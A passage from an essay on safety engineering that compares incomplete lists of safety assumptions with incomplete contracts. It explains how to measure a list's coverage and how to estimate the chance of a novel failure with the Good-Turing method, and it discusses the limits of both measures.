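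The theory of incomplete contracts is a weaker argument against completeness than it may seem, because it explains why contracts are incomplete in practice, and does so partly by the cost of planning. Two companies trading office furniture have little reason to plan for rare disasters, but an aircraft manufacturer has good reason to. Cost is therefore a weaker objection when the stakes are higher, although the difficulty of foreseeing every event remains as strong an objection as before.

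*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999), a well-known reply within economics, showed that under certain conditions the parties to a contract need not foresee the events themselves. They only need to foresee how well or badly off they might end up, because they can write the contract in those terms and fill in the details later. In hazard analysis, STPA similarly starts from losses instead of causes. A fuse protects a circuit from excess current even when nobody predicted the cause, and hedging actions like this do not depend on a complete list of assumptions.

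General safeguards still depend on a complete enough list of losses and on having time to act. The designers of the anti-theft device had presumably not listed "a ferry cannot unload" as a loss. At Moerdijk, the pressure relief was a general safeguard, but the pressure rose too fast for it. The parties in Maskin and Tirole's model can fill in the details once they know what has happened, but a pilot without brakes for nine seconds doesn't have time to do that.

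The practical lesson from contracts is to settle in advance who decides cases the document doesn't cover. For a safety claim, this means naming someone who has the authority to stop the system when something happens that isn't on the list, without first having to prove that it should have been. The assumption is then that this person will notice the event and be willing to act. The history of the Washington helicopter route shows that authority alone is not enough.

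### Closer to what?

Nobody knows how many assumptions a complete list would contain. There may not even be a definite number, since auditors in the British defense study had trouble matching entries and Jackson argues that exceptions are unlimited. If there is no definite number, calling a list 90% complete has no clear meaning.

This objection is sound against percentages of that kind, but a team can still measure progress. After finishing the list, it can record every incident and check whether the assumption that failed was listed. If four of the next 50 incidents involved an unlisted assumption that failed, the list covered 92% of those incidents. The team can calculate this without knowing how many assumptions exist.

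Statisticians can even estimate the chance of a surprise before it happens. In 1953 I. J. Good published a method that he credited to Alan Turing. In a collection of n observations, count the kinds that have appeared exactly once, n1. The chance that the next observation will be of a kind never seen before is roughly

n1 ÷ n

Suppose an airline has 200 incident reports, each assigned to the one assumption that failed, and 14 assumptions appear in only one report. The chance that the next incident will involve an assumption that has not failed before is about 14 ÷ 200, or 7%. This estimate does not require knowing the total number of assumptions. Many one-time failures suggest that many other assumptions have yet to fail.

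Both measures give most weight to failures that happen often. A team could calculate excellent coverage from thousands of minor incidents while its list omits an assumption that has never failed but whose failure would kill everyone aboard. The team can limit the count to serious incidents, but safe industries have few of those, so the estimate becomes unreliable where people most want it. Companies that avoid recording hazards may also avoid recording incidents.

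The estimate also depends on the next incident coming from the same conditions as the last 200. Expecting this is reasonable for worn parts and bad weather, but not after a new kind of aircraft is introduced, a budget is cut or attackers change their goals. The estimate will then stay at a reassuring 7% until enough new incidents are reported to change it.
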